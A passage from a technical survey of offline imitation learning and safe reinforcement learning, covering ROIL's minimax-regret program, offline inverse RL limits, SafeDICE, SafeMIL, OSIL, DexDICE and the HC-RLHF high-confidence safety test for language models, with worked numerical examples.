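They then made the floor slippery partway through a run. The physical error rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but disagreement fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks had learned to ignore how the block responded to a push, so there was no reason for their predictions to diverge when that response changed. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more varied ensemble to solve the problem.

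MILO's networks predict the robot's physical state directly, so they may do better. MILO's guarantee also doesn't cover dynamics that change after the log ends. But the experiment shows that low disagreement alone doesn't prove a model is accurate.

### Regret to every plausible demonstrator (ROIL)

MILO treats the demonstrated pairs as a fair sample of where the demonstrator spends time, but a teacher may show only the hardest situations or label a set of unconnected states. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) addresses this mismatch for cloning. Robust offline imitation learning (*ROIL*; Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses only which action the demonstrator took in each recorded state, so it does not rely on how often the demonstrator visited each one.

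Let Π(D) be the set of all policies that take the demonstrated action in every demonstrated state. In other states they can do anything. ROIL chooses

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi(D)}\;\max_{\pi_E\in\Pi(D)}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\big(\rho(\pi_E,r)-\rho(\pi,r)\big)$$

where ρ is expected return and ℛ contains every weighted sum of the features whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1. The learner minimises its largest possible regret, meaning its shortfall against any plausible demonstrator under any of these rewards.

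To turn this into a linear program, Doko and colleagues search over occupancy measures, as BROIL does. Let Υ be the set of occupancy measures that belong to policies in Π(D), which never take an undemonstrated action in a demonstrated state. With u for the learner, v for the plausible demonstrator, Φ for the feature matrix and w for the weights, the problem becomes

$$\min_{u\in\Upsilon}\;\max_{\|w\|_1\le1}\;\max_{v\in\Upsilon}\;(v-u)^\top\Phi w$$

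The unknowns v and w multiply each other, which a linear program can't handle directly. The derivation gets around this in four steps:

1. Fix u and take the best v for each w. The result is a maximum of linear functions of w, so it is convex.
2. A convex function reaches its maximum over this set of weights at a corner. Each corner puts a weight of 1 or −1 on a single feature, so k features give only 2k corners.
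3. For each corner, compute b(w), the largest value of v^⊤Φw over all v in Υ. This is an ordinary planning problem with a known reward.
4. Solve the linear program

$$\min_{t,\,u\in\Upsilon}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge b(w)-u^\top\Phi w\ \text{ for every corner } w$$

If the demonstrator is deterministic and the dynamics are correct, the smallest t also bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than the demonstrator under any reward in the class, because the true demonstrator is one of the plausible ones.

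### The central point

Suppose the only two features are discounted time in the right lane, which ranges from 4 to 8 among the plausible demonstrators, and discounted time on the shoulder, which ranges from 0 to 2. A policy with totals of 6 and 1 differs from every plausible demonstrator by at most 2 on either feature, so its largest regret is 2. No policy can do better, because any other right-lane total is more than 2 away from at least one of 4 and 8.

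ROIL's solution is the Chebyshev centre of the plausible demonstrators, the point that minimises the greatest distance to any of them. Distance means the largest gap on any single feature, so the solution is the centre of the smallest square (or cube, with more features) that contains them all. ROIL gets this measure of distance by limiting the sum of the absolute weights, and it does so because finding the centre is NP-hard for many other measures.

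A central policy isn't necessarily a cautious one. In the lane example, policies that spend 0, 1 or 2 units of time on the shoulder all have the same largest regret, so ROIL ranks them equally. Doko and colleagues give a starker example, in which one action from the starting state leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to a state with a reward of −1. The demonstrations show only the good state, not the action that leads to it, so ROIL takes each action half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return is 0, compared with 9 for the demonstrator.

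A method that counts visits could do well here because the good state appears often in the data. Doko and colleagues therefore suggest ways to add such evidence when it is reliable. One is to consider only occupancy measures close to the recorded one, which gives essentially the same error bound as the older methods. Another, ROIL-P, discards rewards under which the demonstrator would be far from optimal.

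### Failing with the right action shown in every state

Counting visits can also fail badly. Doko and colleagues construct a problem with two states, A and B. In the version below, the action "stay" keeps the agent in A 99% of the time and otherwise moves it to B. The action "leave" always leads to B, and the agent can never get out of B. The demonstrator always chooses "stay". The dataset contains one demonstration for each state, so it shows the right action in both.

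Let the discount factor be 0.9 and let 99% of runs start in A. The discounted visits are then:

| | Staying in A | Leaving A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 9.083 | 0 | 0.917 |
| Estimate from the dataset | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Policy that always leaves | 0 | 0.990 | 9.010 |
| Policy closest to the estimate | 5.000 | 0.445 | 4.555 |

(These figures come from the flow constraints. The formula for the demonstrator's visits in the ROIL paper doesn't satisfy those constraints and gives a negative number here.)

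The estimate gives both states equal weight because each appears once. LPAL, a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's game, selects the policy whose largest gap from the estimate is smallest. That gap is 4.083 for the demonstrator's policy and 0.445 for the policy in the last row, so LPAL selects the last one, even though that policy leaves A on 8% of its steps there. If each step in A gives a reward of 1, that policy's return is 5.4 and the demonstrator's is 9.1. More demonstrations in the same proportions wouldn't change the result. GAIL fails in the same way when its entropy term is removed.

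Only one policy is consistent with this dataset, so ROIL recovers it exactly, as does simple cloning. ROIL's advantage over cloning is that it can plan in states that nobody demonstrated.

Doko and colleagues compared the methods on a 40-by-40 grid with up to 10,000 demonstrated state-action pairs. When the pairs came from the demonstrator's own trajectories, LPAL did very well. When a random policy chose the states and the demonstrator supplied only the actions, LPAL and GAIL did poorly, and more data didn't necessarily help. ROIL worked well in both cases, though it could be very conservative with little data. ROIL-P reduced this problem considerably. ROIL has been formulated only for problems with finitely many states and actions.

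### What "offline" means in ROIL

ROIL needs the transition probabilities for the flow constraints in Υ and for the planning required to compute b(w). The demonstrations can't supply these probabilities because they list states and actions but no next states, and the paper doesn't estimate them from other data. ROIL therefore takes the transition matrix as given. A poster by Doko and colleagues supports this reading, since it describes inverse reinforcement learning as learning from demonstrations "and a model of the environment".

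ROIL is thus offline in the sense that it uses no new demonstrations and no interaction during training, but it still needs a dynamics model. It fits Shin and colleagues' 2021 description of safe methods that depend on a model or interaction, while MILO is fully offline.

A user could estimate the matrix from a log, but errors in it would weaken the bound. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, prove that if every next-state distribution is within a total variation distance η of the truth, a policy's normalised occupancy measure shifts by at most η/(1 − γ). If η is 1% and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the shift is at most 10%. For a feature between 0 and 1, the discounted total has a maximum of 10 and could be wrong by up to 1. Since ROIL compares two policies, its regret bound would have to rise by up to 2. With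 a discount factor of 0.99, the same 1% error allows a shift of 100%, which makes the bound useless.

The log would also need broader coverage than MILO's. ROIL considers every policy consistent with the demonstrations, so the estimated matrix has to be accurate in every state those policies might reach.

### Rewards that a log can't rule out

Missing data about the dynamics also limits what can be learned about the reward from demonstrations. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Checking whether a reward belongs to this set requires comparing the demonstrator's actions with the alternatives. If the log has no data on where an alternative leads, even an infinite amount of the same data may not settle whether the reward belongs to the set.

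Suppose a driver goes straight at a junction and collects a total reward of 5. Nobody in the log turns. Depending on where the turn leads, the later reward could be anything from 0 to 10. The verdict on a candidate reward function then depends on the immediate reward that it gives for turning:

| Immediate reward for turning | Possible total for turning | Is going straight optimal? |
|---|---|---|
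| −6 | −6 to 4 | Yes, wherever the turn leads |
| 0 | 0 to 10 | Unknown |
| 6 | 6 to 16 | No, wherever the turn leads |

If another log shows that the turn leads to a later reward of 3, the middle row changes to yes. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with enough data, logs can identify two sets of rewards exactly. The smaller set contains the rewards that are feasible under all dynamics consistent with the log, and the larger contains those feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and no tighter bounds can be learned from the data.

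The algorithm PIRLO estimates both sets from a finite log. It uses pessimism to shrink the smaller set and enlarge the larger one, so that with high probability the true set still lies between them. A user can then check whether a proposed reward is feasible, infeasible or undecided. This guarantee adds a term to the amount of data that is sufficient. The term grows with the sixth power of the number of steps in the task, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 64.

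The limits are most severe when the only data come from a deterministic demonstrator. If the reward depends only on the state, such data cannot rule out any reward. The data don't include the effects of actions the demonstrator didn't take, so in each state every other action might have the same effect as the demonstrated one. The choice of action would then make no difference, and the demonstrator would be optimal under any reward.

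Few useful rewards can be confirmed as feasible either. Lazzati and colleagues prove that a reward is certain to be feasible only if it gives the demonstrated action at least as high an immediate reward as every alternative. This excludes a reward under which braking is unpleasant now but prevents a crash later, because the log doesn't show that failing to brake causes the crash. They note that this brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioral cloning. Records of other drivers who didn't brake can solve the problem. Learning from preferences between recorded trajectories avoids it, because the likelihood of those preferences doesn't involve the dynamics.

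Later methods recover a single reward offline under additional assumptions. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) does so without estimating transition probabilities, and concludes that imitation is strictly easier than recovering the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a bound on the error in the recovered reward that includes a coverage constant. This constant is finite only if the demonstrator sometimes takes each action a chosen reference policy would take, which a deterministic demonstrator generally doesn't.

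When several rewards remain feasible, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over all of them. It also reports the size of that loss, so a user can see when the data are too uninformative for the task. If the task is to output a reward, the answer is again a Chebyshev centre, here of the set of feasible rewards, and it may lie outside that set.

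### Newer bounds for learned models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, separate two sources of loss for a policy π trained inside a learned model:

$$V(\pi_E)-V(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{TV}}\big(d_E,\hat d^{\pi}\big)+\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here V is expected return, R is the largest absolute reward, and D_TV is the total variation distance between the demonstrator's occupancy measure and the learner's inside the model. ε is the model's average error over the states and actions that the learner visits in the real environment. With R = 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and both D_TV and ε at 1%, the imitation term is 0.2 and the model error term is 1.8, so a small model error can matter far more than a small imitation error.

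A user can estimate the first term from the demonstrations and the model, but measuring ε directly would require running the policy. MILO's bound is easier to use offline because its model error is an average over the demonstrator's states. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) similarly separates prediction error from imitation error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) considers cases where both the reward and the dynamics are learned, and divides the error in a policy's value into a part for each.

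Chen and colleagues also point out that a policy avoiding uncertain states never collects data about them, so the model doesn't learn how to recover from a disturbance. Their method lets a second policy explore for 150 steps of each 500-step episode, choosing uncertain states from which the main policy should be able to recover. The exploration improved imitation, but it requires new interaction.

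Agrawal and colleagues stay offline and prepare for dynamics that differ from those in the demonstrations. They minimise the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's actions, averaged over the worst state distribution that slightly changed dynamics could produce. To avoid needing a transition matrix, they include the next state s′ in the occupancy measure, which turns the flow constraint into

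$$\sum_{s'}d(s,a,s')=\pi_E(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}d(\tilde s,\tilde a,s)\Big]$$

The method can then represent changed dynamics by giving different weights to the recorded transitions. ROIL would still need the matrix because it has to compare different policies under the same dynamics. Reweighting also can't add a transition that nobody recorded, such as a skid in a log of dry roads. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses a similar worst-case objective to choose among policies that a pretrained model can already represent.

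*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) questions whether offline planning needs explicit pessimism. It optimises average performance over the dynamics models that fit the log, and constructs a problem in which planning for the worst of these models provably leads to a suboptimal policy. But an average gives little weight to an unlikely model in which the policy does serious harm, so this approach may suit a user who wants high expected return better than one who wants a safety guarantee.

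## Learning what to avoid from unsafe trajectories

MILO and ROIL need good demonstrations, but some organisations instead have a few recordings in which something went wrong. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of the black box of a crashed car and the toxic replies that chatbot users report. The rest of the log is large and unlabelled, and mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. The log contains no rewards, and nobody has marked which steps of the unsafe trajectories were dangerous.

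The usual way to state the goal is to measure harm by a cost c, separate from the reward r, and to limit the expected total cost to b:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b$$

The limit applies only to the average over runs. Here the learner has access to neither r nor c. SafeDICE and its two successors, SafeMIL and OSIL, assume that the logged trajectories, both safe and unsafe, perform the task well, so a policy that imitates only the safe part of the log should also perform well.

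### Subtracting unsafe behaviour from the log (SafeDICE)

An obvious approach is to imitate the log while maximising the distance from the unsafe examples. Jang and colleagues point out that this is unstable with the usual measure, the KL divergence, because it has no upper limit. (*UNIQ* (2024) does maximise a distance from the unsafe policy, using inverse Q-learning.) SafeDICE subtracts instead. If unsafe behaviour makes up a share α of the log, the visit frequencies d satisfy

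$$d_{\text{log}}=(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{safe}}+\alpha\,d_{\text{unsafe}},\qquad d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_{\text{log}}-\alpha\,d_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\alpha}$$

The share α is unknown, but the frequencies contain a clue to it, as this made-up example shows:

| | Cruising | Braking at a red light | Running a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drivers | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Unsafe drivers | 60% | 10% | 30% |
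| Log, 40% from unsafe drivers | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Log frequency ÷ unsafe frequency | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The smallest ratio in the last row equals α because safe drivers never run red lights. If they sometimes did, the smallest ratio would be slightly above α. As long as safe drivers do some unsafe thing at most ε times as often as unsafe drivers, the estimate of d_safe is within a total variation distance ε of the truth. (The paper prints a slightly smaller bound, ε/(1 + ε), but its proof contains a sign error.)

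The algorithm has five steps, none of which needs a dynamics model or new rollouts:

1. Train a classifier c(s, a) to tell the state-action pairs in the unsafe examples from those in the log. Its ideal output is d_unsafe/(d_log + d_unsafe), so 1/c − 1 estimates the ratio in the table.
2. Set α to the smallest value of 1/c − 1 in the log, minus 0.00001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.
3. Give each logged pair a score, which estimates the logarithm of d_safe/d_log:

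$$r_\alpha=\log\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{1/c-1}\Big)-\log(1-\alpha)$$

4. Fit a function ν of the state by minimising

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\log\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\Big[e^{\,r_\alpha(s,a)+\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s)}\Big]$$

5. Clone the log, weighting each pair by e^(r_α + γν(s′) − ν(s)).

In the example, the scores alone would multiply the weight of braking by 1.36 and reduce the weight of running a red light to almost zero. The fourth step enforces the same kind of flow constraints as BROIL's linear program, but uses logged next states instead of a transition matrix. When Jang and colleagues removed this step on a walking task, performance fell.

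The second step uses the classifier's most extreme output over the whole log, so in principle an error on a single pair can change α.

### Inferring a cost for each step (SafeMIL and OSIL)

SafeDICE compares frequencies and does not estimate how dangerous a step is. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) infers a cost for each step from labels on whole trajectories. It uses multiple instance learning, a technique for data in which labels apply to groups of examples, called bags.

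SafeMIL replaces the first four steps of SafeDICE. It draws one bag of K trajectories from the unsafe examples and another from the log. A neural network ĉ predicts a cost between 0 and 1 for each step, and a bag's score is its average predicted total:

$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)$$

Training uses the Bradley-Terry model to push the unsafe bag's score above the log bag's. With one trajectory per bag (K = 1), the logged trajectory might itself be unsafe, which would make the comparison misleading. If half the log is safe, a bag of eight has a 99.6% chance of containing at least one safe trajectory. Its average cost should then be lower than the unsafe bag's, provided that all unsafe trajectories have about the same cost. The experiments used bags of 128 short segments.

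SafeMIL then trains a policy to imitate the logged trajectories, weighting each one by e^(−predicted cost/β). The experiments use β = 0.5, so a trajectory with a predicted cost of 1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a predicted cost of 3.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, keep the comparison between unsafe and logged trajectories but change how the policy uses the predicted costs. SafeMIL can only imitate some recorded trajectories more than others. OSIL also trains a critic Q_c, which predicts the long-run cost of an action under the current policy, and adds it to the cloning loss:

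$$-\,\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

Here α is a penalty weight, unrelated to the share that α denotes in SafeDICE. It rises when the policy's actions have higher predicted costs than the recorded actions. If the predicted costs are higher by 1 everywhere, the weight is 2.7 times as large as when they are equal.

This loss penalises cost but doesn't enforce the limit b, because b isn't part of it. A real limit, such as 25 collisions, would also be hard to apply because the predicted costs have no units. OSIL's theorem bounds how far return can fall below the log's if the policy stays close to the logged behaviour, but it gives no such bound for cost.

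OSIL allows a wider range of trajectories in the log than SafeDICE does, including those of intermediate cost. Its cost network is also trained to give neighbouring steps similar internal representations. Removing this extra objective raised the average cost across the test tasks.

### Results in simulation

All three methods used simulated tasks with hidden costs, such as penalties for exceeding a speed limit or entering a hazardous area.

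| Method | Tasks | Unsafe examples | Unlabelled trajectories | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDICE | 5 | 10 to 80 | 2,000 to 5,000 | Worst 10% of runs |
| SafeMIL | 6 | 50 | 200 | Worst 20% of runs |
| OSIL | 6 | 50 | Varies (673 on one task) | Worst 20% of runs |

The baselines included ordinary cloning, cloning weighted by a classifier, and a preference method that ranks every logged trajectory above every unsafe example. The OSIL and SafeMIL tests also included SafeDICE.

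The next table gives SafeDICE's results on three control tasks. The last method in each group, COptiDICE, is an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true rewards and costs.

| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Runs over the limit | Cost in worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Cloning | 100.2 | 184 | 48% | 393 |
| | SafeDICE | 99.9 | 155 | 34% | 404 |
| | COptiDICE | 108.0 | 98 | 6% | 184 |
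| Walker | Cloning | 98.4 | 152 | 22% | 531 |
| | SafeDICE | 99.7 | 69 | 0% | 125 |
| | COptiDICE | 98.1 | 78 | 1% | 160 |
| Quadruped | Cloning | 100.2 | 178 | 38% | 328 |
| | SafeDICE | 99.7 | 148 | 24% | 309 |
| | COptiDICE | 87.4 | 130 | 16% | 263 |

On Walker, SafeDICE used only ten unsafe examples and did better than an algorithm with far more information. The best baseline without cost labels, classifier-weighted cloning, exceeded the limit in 11% of runs. On Cartpole, SafeDICE lowered the average cost but not the cost of the worst runs. Jang and colleagues attribute this to some random starting positions that make a violation unavoidable, but that can't be the main reason, because COptiDICE exceeded the limit in only 6% of runs.

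SafeDICE also had the lowest costs on two navigation tasks. On the one that involves pressing a series of buttons, its return was low because the safe demonstrations averaged a return of only 8.3, compared with 21.9 for the unsafe ones.

For SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues report costs relative to the average cost of a COptiDICE policy, so a negative figure means a cost below that average. They scale returns so that 1 matches COptiDICE and 0 matches a random policy.

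| Task | Lowest average cost of any baseline | SafeMIL, average cost | SafeMIL, worst 20% | SafeMIL, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 6.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| Circling | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 | 0.94 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 1.46 |
| Pressing buttons | −15.4 | −10.3 | 97.2 | 0.95 |

SafeMIL had the lowest average cost on four tasks, but the preference method did much better on the circling task. Burnwal and colleagues summarise the results as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline. This ratio compares the methods' differences from the reference policy's cost, not the costs themselves, so it can become very large when SafeMIL's cost is close to the reference. SafeDICE did poorly in these tests. On Swimmer, its average cost was 142.6 above the reference, compared with 89.8 for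 ordinary cloning.

OSIL's average and tail costs were close to those of a different reference policy, also trained on true rewards and costs. Averaged over the six tasks, the best baseline's cost was about 2.8 times OSIL's, again on a relative scale. Burnwal and colleagues also compared the cost network's predicted totals for logged trajectories with the true totals. The network recovered the true totals on three tasks and partly recovered them on the other three. On the circling task, OSIL did better with the true costs than with the learned ones.

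### Why a low average cost is not a bound

SafeMIL's result on the button task shows how an average can hide bad runs and make a policy look safer than the reference. Its average cost was 10.3 below the reference, but the worst fifth of its runs averaged 97.2 above it, so the other four fifths must have averaged about 37 below it.

CVaR reflects such runs, but a measured CVaR is still an estimate. Burnwal and colleagues tested each SafeMIL policy on 50 runs, so the worst 20% is ten runs. Their confidence intervals describe variation between five training runs and don't limit the cost of any one policy. If a policy had no violations in 50 independent runs, we could say with 95% confidence only that its violation rate was below 5.8%. Jang and colleagues used 500 runs per policy, and with no violations in that many runs, the limit would be 0.6%.

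Both limits would also require running the policy and knowing the true costs. An offline user could instead ask people to label a random held-out sample of the log as safe or unsafe, treat the label as a reward, and apply the importance-sampling bound described earlier. The existing unsafe examples can't serve as that sample because somebody selected them for being unsafe. None of the three algorithms includes such a test.

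### When the examples miss a hazard

Suppose some logged drivers tailgate, but every example labelled unsafe shows a driver running a red light. SafeDICE subtracts nothing from the frequency of tailgating, then divides by 1 − α to make the remaining frequencies add up to 1. With α = 0.4, tailgating that made up 6% of the log becomes 10% of the behaviour to imitate. The method therefore imitates an unlabelled hazard more than plain cloning would, unless the flow constraints reduce its weight.

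SafeMIL and OSIL have a similar problem. Their cost networks learn to predict lower costs for logged trajectories than for unsafe examples. Behaviour that appears only in the log therefore tends to get a low predicted cost, even if it is dangerous.

Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not learn to avoid hazards missing from the examples. In one test, they added low-reward trajectories to the set of examples to avoid, which left dangerous behaviour underrepresented. None of the methods then learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. On the circling task, OSIL gradually became less safe as the number of unsafe examples was reduced from 50 to 5, though it still beat the baselines. Its performance also declined as the share of mislabelled examples rose, but it outperformed the baselines when 20% were mislabelled.

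### Learning from a safe expert and a fast one (DexDICE)

A user can avoid relying on a complete list of hazards by collecting examples of safe behaviour and treating everything else as forbidden. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, combine such examples with demonstrations of high performance. The safe demonstrations may be slow, and the high-performing ones may be unsafe. Writing d_fast for the visit frequencies of the second group, the method solves

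$$\min_d\;D_{\text{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{fast}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{supp}(d)\subseteq\text{supp}(d_{\text{safe}})$$

where d must also satisfy the flow constraints, and supp(d) is the set of state-action pairs with a frequency above zero. The constraint limits what the policy may do but not how often. If cautious drivers overtake on 2% of steps and fast drivers on 20%, the policy may overtake on 20%. A method that matches the safe drivers' frequencies would be pulled towards 2%.

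DexDICE follows SafeDICE's procedure with two main changes. It scores each pair by the logarithm of d_fast/d_log and adds a learned bonus for pairs inside the safe region. A second classifier identifies that region by comparing the safe demonstrations with the log. The threshold on this classifier's score rejects roughly the lowest-scoring fraction κ of the safe demonstrations' own pairs (1% by default).

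Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks, using ten safe trajectories, ten high-performing ones and the whole log. They compared it with nine alternatives, including cloning the high-performing demonstrations and DemoDICE-S, which matches the frequencies of both kinds of expert. Each cell shows the average return, the average cost and the number of tasks within the cost limit. The limit is a cost of 1.

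| Tasks | Cloning | DemoDICE-S | DexDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21) | 0.46; 1.99; 3 | 0.27; 0.68; 18 | 0.37; 0.71; 17 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.57; 1.47; 1 | 0.46; 1.02; 5 | 0.59; 0.63; 7 |
| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.76; 1.68; 1 | 0.33; 0.28; 9 | 0.50; 0.69; 7 |

DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 tasks and DemoDICE-S on 32, but DexDICE had higher returns in all three groups. In a separate comparison, SafeDICE exceeded the limit on 20 of the 38 tasks, which Seo and colleagues attribute to gaps in its unsafe examples. COptiDICE exceeded it on 19 despite having the true costs. These counts use average cost rather than CVaR, so a policy with zero cost in half its runs and 1.8 times the limit in the other half would count as safe.

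Seo and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, an ideal policy confined to the estimated safe region never enters the unsafe region. The theorem requires every pair in the safe demonstrations to be safe, the classifier's error to be small everywhere, and κ to exceed a sampling margin. For κ = 1% and 95% confidence, meeting the margin condition takes more than 18,400 independent pairs from these demonstrations. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps would provide only 10,000 pairs, and neighbouring steps are not independent.

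The benchmark doesn't guarantee the first condition either. It counts a trajectory as safe if its total cost is below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, so a safe trajectory can contain some steps that incur a cost. The trained policy also differs from the ideal one because it gives every action some probability. Replacing each proposed action with one inside the safe region reduces this problem, but a state may have no such action.

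A test on a wheeled robot used one operator's joystick recordings of ten fast runs, ten cautious ones and 94 others. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, taking 16.9 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the cautious runs succeeded in eight trials and took 36.0 seconds. Ten trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a policy that fails 20% of the time would still succeed in all ten about 11% of the time.

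Constraint learning can also find hazards without recorded accidents, but it needs more information about the task. ICSDICE, the method in Quan, Xu and Liu's *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, uses observed rewards and an expert's demonstrations. It treats behaviour as risky if a policy with higher returns would do it more often than the expert does. If a driver could save time by using the hard shoulder but never does, driving there is probably forbidden. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, ICSDICE had high returns but exceeded the cost limit on 22 of the 38 tasks.

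### Where the simulator was still used

All four methods train without interaction, but most of their evidence depends on a simulator. Jang and colleagues produced their demonstrations by training agents online with the true rewards and costs. The other simulated tests mostly used existing logs from policies trained in simulators, and the researchers selected the safe or unsafe examples by their true costs. In every study, the researchers measured the finished policies' safety by running them.

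Tuning is also a problem, because a user without a simulator can't try several settings and keep the safest. Jang and colleagues tried eight settings for each of two baselines and kept the best performer, whereas SafeDICE calculates the corresponding quantity, α, from the data. This makes SafeDICE's advantage over these baselines more convincing. With OSIL, the user must choose the penalty's base strength. Burnwal and colleagues used 0.01 for the speed tasks and 0.005 for navigation, and found that results on the circling task were sensitive to this choice.

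Such tuning improved DexDICE's results. With κ = 1%, it stayed within the limit on 31 tasks. When Seo and colleagues instead chose κ separately for each task after seeing the test results, it stayed within the limit on five more. On one driving task, the average cost fell from 1.76 to 0.85 times the limit.

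## A high-confidence safety test for language models (HC-RLHF)

The methods in the last section learn what to avoid, but none tests the finished policy before its first use. High-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (HC-RLHF), a method for language models, includes such a test. It returns a model only if a test on newly sampled replies shows, with a chosen confidence, that the average harm of the model's replies is below a limit. Sampling replies takes only computing time, so the test needs neither a physical simulator nor estimates from old logs. However, a learned model measures the harm, and its measurements may be wrong.

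### Algorithms that may return no solution

HC-RLHF belongs to a family called Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named after a character in Asimov's *Foundation*. Most learning algorithms search for the solution with the best score. A user who wants to prevent some behaviour has to add a penalty to that score, and choosing its size takes expertise or extra data. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user instead supplies a measure g of the behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm's designer must then ensure that

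$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where a(D) is the solution that algorithm a produces from data D. If the data are too few to show that a solution is acceptable, the algorithm can return "No Solution Found". This counts as safe, because the user can keep the existing system.

Thomas and colleagues published the framework in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They tested it on insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, using daily logs from an initial treatment policy and treating more frequent low blood sugar as the unacceptable outcome. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data.

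HC-RLHF's two-stage design appeared earlier in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Thomas and colleagues used a fifth of the logged trajectories to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it once, with the off-policy bounds described earlier in this report. To choose the candidate, they predicted the bound each policy would get in the test and looked for a good policy that should pass. With little data, this search tends to find policies that look excellent but fail the test. One remedy is to consider only mixtures of the new policy and the old one.

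### Training a candidate under a strict limit

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combine this design with Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that uses separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. HC-RLHF has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to comparisons of which reply is more helpful, and a cost model to comparisons of which is more harmful. Both use the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Needs no new replies.
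2. Set some prompts aside for the safety test. Needs no new replies.
3. Train the language model on the other prompts to maximise reward under a strict cost limit. **Needs new replies from the current model.**
4. Have the trained candidate answer the held-out prompts. Return it if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found". **Needs new replies from the candidate.**

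Safe RLHF requires only that the average cost is at most a limit τ. The third step of HC-RLHF adds a margin:

$$\bar C+K\,s_C\le\tau,\qquad K=\frac{4\,t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2\,t_{1-\delta,n-1}}{\sqrt n}$$

Here C̄ and s_C are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted costs, B is the number of replies in a training batch, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in experiments. Some of the many slightly different models considered during training look safe by luck, and the margin allows for this.

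With 128 replies per batch, 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 10%, K is about 0.50, so the average cost in training has to be about half a standard deviation below the limit. The final test requires a gap of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that meets the training requirement should pass easily.

Because the margin grows with the spread of the costs, a model can satisfy the constraint by making its costs less variable as well as by lowering them. In the training formula, a reply whose cost is already more than two standard deviations below the average gets a higher penalty if its cost falls further, because this increases the spread.

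### The test with five replies

For m held-out replies, the upper bound is

$$U=\bar C+\frac{s_C}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,m-1}$$

The made-up example below uses five replies from each of two candidates, a limit of 0 and δ = 10%, so t is 1.53.

| Candidate | Costs | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4, −3, −2, −2, 1 | −2.0 | 1.9 | −0.7 | Return the model |
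| B | −4, −3, −2, −2, 7 | −0.8 | 4.4 | 2.2 | No Solution Found |

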